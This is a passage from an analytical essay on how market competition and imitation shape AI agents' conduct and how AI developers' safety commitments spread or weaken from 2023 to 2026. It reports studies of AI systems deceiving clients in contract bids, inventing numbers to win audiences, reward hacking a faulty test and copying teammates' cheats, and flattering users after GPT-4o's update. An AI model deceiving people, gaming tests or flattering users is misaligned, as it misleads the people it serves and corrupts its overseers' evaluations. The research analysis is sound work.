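The agents in this simulation behaved morally because they were prompted to. The universal agents' prompt prohibits all robbery and fighting, while the selfish agents' prompt instructs them to lie, steal or fight if necessary. Another model guessed each agent's type from its actions and was right 89% of the time.

Ziheng and colleagues accept that the prompts determine how individual agents behave, but say they don't determine which type will last. That is a fair reply for the kin-focused agents, who did well in one setting and died out in two others with the same prompt. It is less convincing for the selfish agents, because they are also prompted to put no effort into raising their children. A newborn has 3 units of health, compared with 20 for a founder, and usually needs food from a parent. Selfish lineages may have died out as much from neglecting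 their young as from cheating others. A selfish agent that fed its own children would be a fairer test, although it would then resemble the kin-focused type. Companies and prompts don't have dependent young, so this part of the result has no obvious equivalent in AI markets.

The world favours cooperation in other ways too. The instructions tell every agent that safe hunting usually takes about four hunters, but each type starts with only two members. In three of the four settings, agents can see everyone's type, and the instructions say that type reliably predicts conduct. People and AI agents usually have no such labels to help them decide whom to trust.

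After each hunt, every agent also records on a form whether the agent that got the meat shared it fairly. The other agents have instructions to start planning retaliation if that agent hasn't shared after three steps. The simulation therefore builds in both a norm of sharing and a sanction for breaking it, and doesn't show that agents would invent either. It also can't show whether selfish agents would arise within a moral population, because children always have the same type as their parents.

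The result may also depend on the model. In an earlier version of the study under the same title, Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini and described a few example runs. In those runs, selfish agents took over when communication was limited, because the moral agents spent too long negotiating. With GPT-5-mini in 2026, selfish agents survived in only one of the four runs with limited communication. Ziheng and colleagues repeated the setting with plentiful food on two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and kin-focused agents again did best. They didn't repeat the other three settings, where broader morality had done better than loyalty to family.

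### Why the results differ

The results differ most sharply between the donor game, where Claude became more generous, and the groups of 64, where the majority was selfish. Reputation probably explains much of this difference. A donor can refuse one stingy recipient without hurting anyone else. Willis and colleagues' programs receive only the number of others who cooperated, so they can respond to a free-rider only by ceasing to cooperate with everyone.

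Vallinder and Hughes tested part of this explanation by letting donors see only the recipient's latest gift, without the two earlier links in the chain. Claude agents' cooperation then grew less, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. But the donor game had only twelve agents, so it doesn't show whether reputation would work among hundreds.

AI agents might manage this better than people do, because they could look up a shared record of everyone's past conduct. But when Vallinder and Hughes gave the 2024 models the full history of the game, the models couldn't make use of it. Later models are much more capable, so this may no longer be a serious limit.

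Prices explain why the same model and starting prompt produced careful agents in one of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets and careless ones in the other. Their result also suggests that restraint could spread without anyone paying for it. If agents that treat strangers honestly also make fewer mistakes for their own users, a market that rewards accuracy will also favour honesty. If honesty mainly makes answers longer, a market that charges by length will select against it. The correlation between honesty and the traits a market rewards could be positive in some models and negative in others, and none of these experiments measured it.

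The starting model sets how cooperative the first agents are, which may decide whether cooperation grows or collapses. It also affects how agents rewrite one another's instructions, because some models seem to make the instructions more generous and others less. A developer's training could therefore influence the outcome of selection long after the model goes on sale.

That influence depends on users continuing to choose the model. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model only with copies of itself, so their results don't show whether Claude's generous agents would have survived among GPT-4o's. Willis and colleagues let users switch models, and the most popular model varied by game. Gemini ended with 84% of users in the common pool game with groups of four, and GPT with 87% in the collective risk game with groups of 64. A model that sustains cooperation in one kind of work may therefore lose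 users to a less cooperative model that earns more in another.

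## Experiments on agents that train for competitive success or copy one another

A market can change how AI agents behave even if no agent goes bankrupt. A company can train its model on the answers customers liked, and an agent can rewrite its own instructions after losing a contract. Agents that work together can pick up one another's methods. These processes change existing agents, sometimes within a single task, rather than removing or duplicating them.

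### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two messages on the same subject, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning message. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages.

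The table shows the results of the second version on 1,024 new subjects in each arena. A score of 50% would mean training had made the model no more appealing. GPT-4o judged whether sales pitches were misleading and whether statements and posts contained numbers missing from the source. El and Zou count such numbers as disinformation.

| Arena and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches or invented numbers, before | After |
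|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Success and falsehood both rose in five of the six rows. The trained models also used populist language in more of their campaign statements, with the share rising from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

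El and Zou's abstract reports relative increases, which can sound more dramatic than the underlying counts. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, which is still a clear change. Llama's deceptive marketing rose by 14%, from about 23 pitches to 27. That increase is too small to rely on, because the judge found 18, 26 and 26 misleading pitches in three passes over the untrained model's work. The abstract also pairs the 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the first version of the training, in which misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%.

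Lying can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. Even if all the misleading pitches had won their contests and the rest had won half of theirs, Llama would have won 51.3%, not 55.9%, so most of the gain must have come from pitches that the judge considered acceptable. Thirty-eight human participants also preferred the trained model's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of learning to be appealing than the main reason for the extra sales.

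El and Zou instructed the models in their prompts to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article. These instructions didn't prevent the increases, but they may have made them smaller. El and Zou didn't train models without the instructions for comparison.

The results also depended on how El and Zou simulated the audience. They repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. Misleading pitches and populist language again increased on average, but disinformation in elections didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

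The experiment has no neutral condition like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market. Training a model on randomly chosen examples of its own writing might also make it less accurate. Qwen's sales results suggest something like this may have happened, since its misleading pitches increased although it hardly got better at selling.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and limits. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the private profiles, counted the false claims.

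After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. The table gives averages for six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the instructions neither permitted nor prohibited deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
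| Share of turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

The agents deceived the client in most sessions before they had revised anything, so it is more accurate to say that revision increased deception than that deception emerged spontaneously, as Ying and colleagues describe it. Wins also grew much faster than the number of false claims, so the agents may have learned to tell more convincing lies or to write better bids.

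Some agents received guidance to prioritise honesty when they revised their strategy. Gemini won every contract with this guidance, but the auditor still found more than five false claims per session from it, compared with about 3.7 from agents without the guidance. Although the guidance reduced the share of turns that contained deception, it didn't make the agents honest, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a truthful bidder would have done.

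Ying and colleagues also tested strategies from one scenario in nine others. Qwen won all nine contracts when guided to deceive and six when guided to be honest. A dishonest bidder can adapt a false claim of expertise to almost any contract, while an honest one needs a real strength that suits the client. This is a plausible reason for deception to spread between markets, though nine scenarios is a small sample.

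Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once nearly everyone deceives, a rare honest agent does worse. They can't show this with a single revision; they would have to put a few honest bidders into a population of deceivers and follow them over many rounds.

The client also couldn't check any claim, and bidders had no reputation to lose. In the earlier example of an agent that hides its mistakes, hiding them benefited the agent only if customers discovered fewer than about 9% of them. In the bidding experiment, the client discovered none of the false claims. The experiment shows what agents do when lying is safe, which is realistic in some markets but not in others.

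### Danger without rivals

An agent may behave worse because its survival is at stake, even if it has no competitors. *The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) tested this with a text adventure in which an agent repeatedly chose among four actions and could die. The players were GPT-4o and two small neural networks. One network came from an evolutionary process that kept and varied the networks that best predicted which actions were survivable.

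Waldner and Miikkulainen reported that ethical scores fell as danger rose. The correlation was −0.88 for GPT-4o and −0.74 for the network trained without evolution. The decline for the evolved network could have been due to chance.

Much of this conflict between ethics and survival came from the game's design. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and was prompted to make ethical choices generally harder to reconcile with survival at high danger. At the lowest of the three danger levels used in training, actions that led to survival had an average ethical score of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for fatal ones. At the highest level, the averages were 0.63 for survival and 0.79 for death. An agent that learned only which actions were safe would therefore look less ethical as danger rose.

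GPT-4o also graded the actions, on a scale that gives love 100 points, fear 30 and selfishness 0, so an agent could lose points for running away from a monster even though this wronged no one. Among the evolved networks, how well a network predicted survival was almost uncorrelated with how ethical it was (correlations between −0.03 and 0.03). This is the part of the study closest to selection, and it shows no sign that selection favoured unethical networks.

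### Cheating that spreads among teammates

Agents can also learn misconduct from agents they work with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, whose design and main analysis were fixed in advance. The experiments involved six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

The agents wrote computer programs for problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents either pointed out the fault or handed in a correct program and let it fail that test, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn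 a good score.

In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The table combines results from several experiments, so small differences between rows may reflect differences in design.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No team or record | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
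| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no neighbour who cheated | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour who cheated | 44% |

In teams of 4 and 16, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 44% cheated after reading that sentence. Without it, only 6% of team agents with an empty record cheated.

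Vaid's networks began with one agent instructed to cheat and 64 that submitted honest code. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels showing what had been accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

Warnings worked best before anyone had approved the cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's code had no label, but 82% did if the record marked the code as accepted. An honest agent that warns others after a cheat has been accepted may therefore have little effect, even if everyone reads the warning.

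Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This shows that exposure doesn't corrupt every model, but one good result is a poor basis for ranking developers. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied cheats that spread from small open models to stronger ones. According to Vaid, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often in that study than GPT-5.5 did.

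Cheating spread quickly between agents that could see one another's code, but despite the 94% figure, they passed little of it on to later agents or tasks. The rate of cheating on a second problem in the same conversation was 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

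Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show how readily a cheat can spread once it appears, but not how often one appears in ordinary work.

### Copying success or copying a method

Payoff-biased learning, in which agents copy whoever did best, predicts much of this. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so a cheat was often the only success in the record to copy. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail also cheated more often than agents with an empty record (14% vs. 0%).

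A third of the agents still cheated after a reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, whereas almost none should have if agents copied only what had succeeded. One explanation is that agents could still learn from the teammate's code how to pass the visible tests, and could run those tests themselves to find out that the method worked.

Vaid puts more weight on permission, the idea that agents infer from acceptance what the group tolerates, much as people litter more where others have littered. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even when there was nobody to copy, which supports this explanation. Agents also often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a decision.

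This differs from the models of human groups, in which a large enough fine led people who copied high earners to copy restraint. In Vaid's experiment, a note that the cheat had been penalised reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The agents read about a penalty but had no earnings of their own to lose. To change which behaviour spreads, a sanction may need to affect the copier's own prospects or hide the successful method.

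Copying could also combine with selection. Hu and colleagues found that cheating can lead a system to assign an agent more tasks. If the system judges agents by the same flawed tests, cheaters will seem more capable and get more work, which gives other agents more examples of cheating to copy.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 a similar error affected ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. Its maker, OpenAI, updated the GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

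OpenAI trains models to produce answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

User approval then helped the update pass its final review. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive reactions.

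The update reached all users on April 25. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that people complained the model had become obsequious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The company says it was watching internal signals as well as user feedback, so the complaints may not have been the only reason for the reversal.

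Users could reward individual flattering answers and still object to a model that flatters them habitually. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI reversed the update when keeping it would have damaged the company's reputation, so the reversal is weak evidence of ethical restraint. Customers also notice flattery unusually easily, and they might never complain about a model that helped them in ways that harmed a stranger.

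### How much flattery users want

Later experiments suggest that people like some flattery, but their results conflict on whether more flattery would win more users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality than answers without flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% then chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

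Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering version, using 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the user was inclined to do, and the more flattering version was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

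These findings are compatible if people prefer mild flattery to either none or a lot. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports this view. Its participants were most satisfied with the ordinary chatbot (4.41), less satisfied with the deliberately flattering versions, and least satisfied with an objective one (3.76).

Competition for approval may then keep flattery near the level users like instead of continually raising it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. But the level users like can still be too high. A developer that made its model as objective as possible might lose users, even if the model gave them better advice.

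Mild flattery may do less harm than it appears to. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice from the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together. The more flattering version weakened this effect but did not push them further apart than they would have been without advice. The experiment measured people's own choices, so it doesn't show how flattering one person affects others, for instance when a chatbot supports one side of a quarrel.

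### Competition or a badly chosen target

Competition is only one possible cause of the misconduct in these studies. Vaid's agents were teammates with no prize to compete for, and Waldner and Miikkulainen's agents had no rivals. What El and Zou call competition is a choice between two messages from the same model. A company with no competitors could test two advertisements and train its model on the more popular one, with the same effect on honesty.

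The common problem is that the target measures only part of what matters. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) relates this to a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Someone with several duties who is strongly rewarded for the one that is easy to measure may neglect the others. A program can pass a visible test without being correct, and an answer can please a user without being good advice.

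Changing the target can reverse the result even when agents still compete, as happened in the two arithmetic markets that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated. No study of sales pitches or bids discussed here makes the equivalent comparison between customers who can check claims and customers who can't. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication because they know things the simulated ones don't.

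Competition can still make a bad target more harmful. Suppose a message's appeal is the sum of its real quality and its exaggeration, which vary independently and by the same amount. If an audience picks the most appealing of two messages, the winner's exaggeration is on average 0.4 standard deviations above normal. With ten messages, it is 1.1. The winner's quality rises just as much, so the audience also gains from the extra competition. If people could judge quality alone, the winner would on average be no more exaggerated than any other message, however many rivals it had.

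Competition creates a separate problem when agents' rewards depend on their rank, because an agent can then gain by holding others back. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a simulated society that removes the agent with the lowest contribution to team projects every ten turns. Suppose the two lowest agents have contributed 10 and 9 units, and the one with 9 is about to add 2 more. The agent with 10 can avoid last place either by adding 2 units itself or by blocking the other agent's contribution. An agent that only had to reach a fixed total would not have this reason for sabotage.

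## Safety promises by single developers, 2023 to 2026

Developers can choose their own rules, unlike the agents in these experiments, which worked towards targets that researchers chose. Since 2023, most leading developers have published such rules. Each promise is written and dated, so we can check whether rivals copied it and whether the company kept it when doing so would have delayed a release.

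### How one company's caution is supposed to spread

Amodei argues for a race to the top in which recruits who choose Anthropic for its practices push rivals to match them. The November 2026 essay adds that other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety methods once it publishes them, and that published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes reward good practice as recruits do, and compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

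Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback, since a company that leads its rivals has more influence on them but also speeds up the whole field. He also says the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for leading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

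Mowshowitz's smaller doubt is that applicants who want to show that they fit Anthropic's culture may praise a safety practice they hardly care about. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice helps with hiring. This might still improve safety, but the effect could fade once rivals noticed that they were losing few people over the practice.

### How safety frameworks spread

The clearest case of imitation is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The policy required the company to have stronger safeguards ready, or stop, if tests showed that a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons.

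| Developer | First framework | Time after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | |
| OpenAI | December 2023 (trial version) | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 months |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (fuller version) | 17 and 23 months |

By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The American developers in the table published their first versions before California's SB 53 required them to have one. Part of the test for a race to the top is that rivals adopt a practice before any law requires it, and these developers met that part.

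But governments were already applying pressure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would publish safety frameworks and follow them. The deadline was February 2025, and Meta's framework and xAI's draft appeared that month. Dubach makes the general point in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could explain why rivals' frameworks look alike.

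OpenAI's trial version fits Amodei's account better, since it came out five months before the Seoul summit. But three months is little time for recruits to turn OpenAI down, explain why and get it to change its policy. OpenAI may have started work on its framework earlier, or it may have liked Anthropic's idea. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique of the company, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

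Legislators also copied the idea. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This may prove the most lasting effect of Anthropic's example. But legislation works differently from competition for staff and customers, because a law binds companies that would never have followed the example voluntarily.

### Copying the document without the delay

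A safety framework takes a few people some months to write, but following it can mean holding back a finished product while competitors sell theirs. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describes three cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has examined.

xAI's case depends least on interpretation. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

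In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model itself pursuing harmful aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

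Google updated its Deep Think system the same month. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first pointed to the evaluations of the older model, then said that Google had carried out additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

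Gallagher is arguing for stricter rules, and the companies have answers in all three cases. Still, each company chose to release its model despite the doubt, and no outside body could overrule it. Henrich describes imitators who copy a rich group's ceremonies but accidentally overlook its rules about debt. A developer may deliberately adopt a safety document without the restraint it describes, because the document earns some of the reputation without delaying a release.

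Legal enforcement hasn't closed this gap. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it. Gallagher reports that this document defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue at the time, which was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year. In the models of human groups, a fine that small relative to the gain from breaking a norm doesn't sustain it.

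### Safer is not the same as safe enough

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough. His objection would apply even if rivals had copied the substance of the promises as well. He accepts that competition pushes developers to fix faults that annoy their customers, such as unreliable answers. But he points to the 17 months that Meta took to publish a safety framework as a sign of how slow the race to the top can be.

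The size of the problem depends on how much damage a single company can do. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes the total risk about 10%. If four of them cut their own risk to 0.5%, the total falls to about 4%. Amodei could fairly claim this large improvement as a success. But half of the remaining risk now comes from the one developer that didn't follow, and further effort by the other four would not reduce it.

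Adler concludes that a race to the top also needs a minimum standard for everyone. Amodei now asks for legislation too, so they disagree mainly about how much a company's example can achieve in the meantime.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

A careless rival can also lead more careful companies to weaken their promises. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) introduced a provision that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

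The framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards only after it rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a system and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to prove it. The stated purpose of this last requirement is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

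These limits would prevent a secret retreat, but they still let the least careful developer affect everyone else's standards. On a scale of safeguards from 0 to 10, a company at 8 could drop to 4 if a rival released a dangerous model at 3. Other developers with the same clause could drop to 4 as well, although none of them would have moved first.

The limit about overall risk may also be easiest to meet when the danger is already high, because once anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second unguarded model adds less risk than the first did. The traders who cancelled vaccine donations reasoned similarly when they believed that someone else would make the sale.

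Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change in the same update, which removed the risk of persuasion and disinformation from the framework. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk through other policies.

Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, allowed them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's clause followed six months later. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic's clause, just as it doesn't prove that rivals copied the first frameworks. But if companies can follow each other's example in making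 promises, they can presumably do so in adding exceptions.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic described its policy until February 2026 as "a public commitment" not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, effective February 24, removed that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the more demanding industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

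The existing safeguards stayed in place, including filters that block help with biological weapons. What Anthropic gave up was mainly the promise of stronger ones later. For example, protection against theft by foreign states is now a recommendation for the industry rather than a commitment. An appendix describes how the company will respond to its competitors when it has models that can greatly speed up research in sensitive fields:

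- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce for similar effort, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

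The third rule commits the company in writing to the race to the top, and Williams and Freund would like other companies to copy it. But the rule doesn't require delay, and rivalry puts the most pressure on safety in decisions about delay.

The first two rules also leave a gap. If four developers are nearly level and only three of them are careful, Anthropic has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither rule requires it to wait. A single careless company can create this situation. By contrast, the Californian water users' agreement needed signatures from most rights holders but not all, so one holdout couldn't release everyone else.

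### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

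Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives a reason for the change that doesn't depend on rivals' conduct. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company into a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, says this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. He also argues that no one can currently achieve the highest level of security against state attackers, and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely.

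Events just before the change make the worry about thresholds plausible. One threshold covered models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing harmful aims. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation.

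That sequence supports Karnofsky's account of the pressure, but critics would also expect it from a company escaping a rule that had begun to constrain it. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it hadn't avoided the subject.

### What critics say about the broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the change a matter of trust, because the company abandoned commitments people had relied on. Karnofsky's side can answer that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the exception for careless rivals had existed in some form since 2023. Williams and Freund accept this, but add that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. If a company gains staff and goodwill from a promise that sounds firmer than it is, it is rewarded partly for restraint it never committed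 to.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but ended up fairly positive. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own standard in time. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because the second would tempt the company to argue that its models added little risk. But they also think a real pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, unlike a report that calls the risk unacceptable while the product stays on sale.

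To make up for the change, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals with target dates and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff can use. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one almost three months early by completing an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards. The company still mostly sets the goals and judges the results itself, though an update in April gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews.

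Others had expected the promise to fail. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that such policies "will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company founded for the sake of safety must act like one that maximises profit. The dropped promise fits this claim about selection through funding, but one case can't show that a company that kept its promise would have lost its investors.

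Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the incentives themselves. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that a company building a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely has a duty to do everything it can to change that situation. How strongly these criticisms apply to Anthropic has varied over time, since it supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular but later circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

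### Delays without a promise

Anthropic has held models back since dropping the promise. Under an April clarification to the policy, the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. In November 2026 it delayed its next training run. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

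The Mythos delay began around the time of the change. According to Constantin, Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, after it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners that defend against such attacks. Amodei wrote that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

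By October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was at most eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, so the delay may have used up half of its lead in this skill. The delay was still useful if it gave defenders time to repair their software. But GLM-5.3's progress shows that one developer's delay postpones a danger only until another developer catches up.

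Amodei also describes a case in which the market penalised restraint. Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and rivals sometimes use this to promote their own models. The safeguards bring no obvious benefit to customers who never ask about dangerous organisms, and they give legitimate researchers a reason to switch when the model refuses their questions.

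These examples come from an October argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out in full. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Calvin had listed nine counterexamples, including the dropped promise, computing deals worth $500 billion, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that the deals and the research were ordinary business, defended the new policy as necessary flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled some other matters better. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made real sacrifices but suspects that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

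Both lists are evidence about Anthropic's character. To judge the race to the top, we also need to know how rivals responded, and neither man tells us that for most of the 18 items.

### The Pentagon dispute

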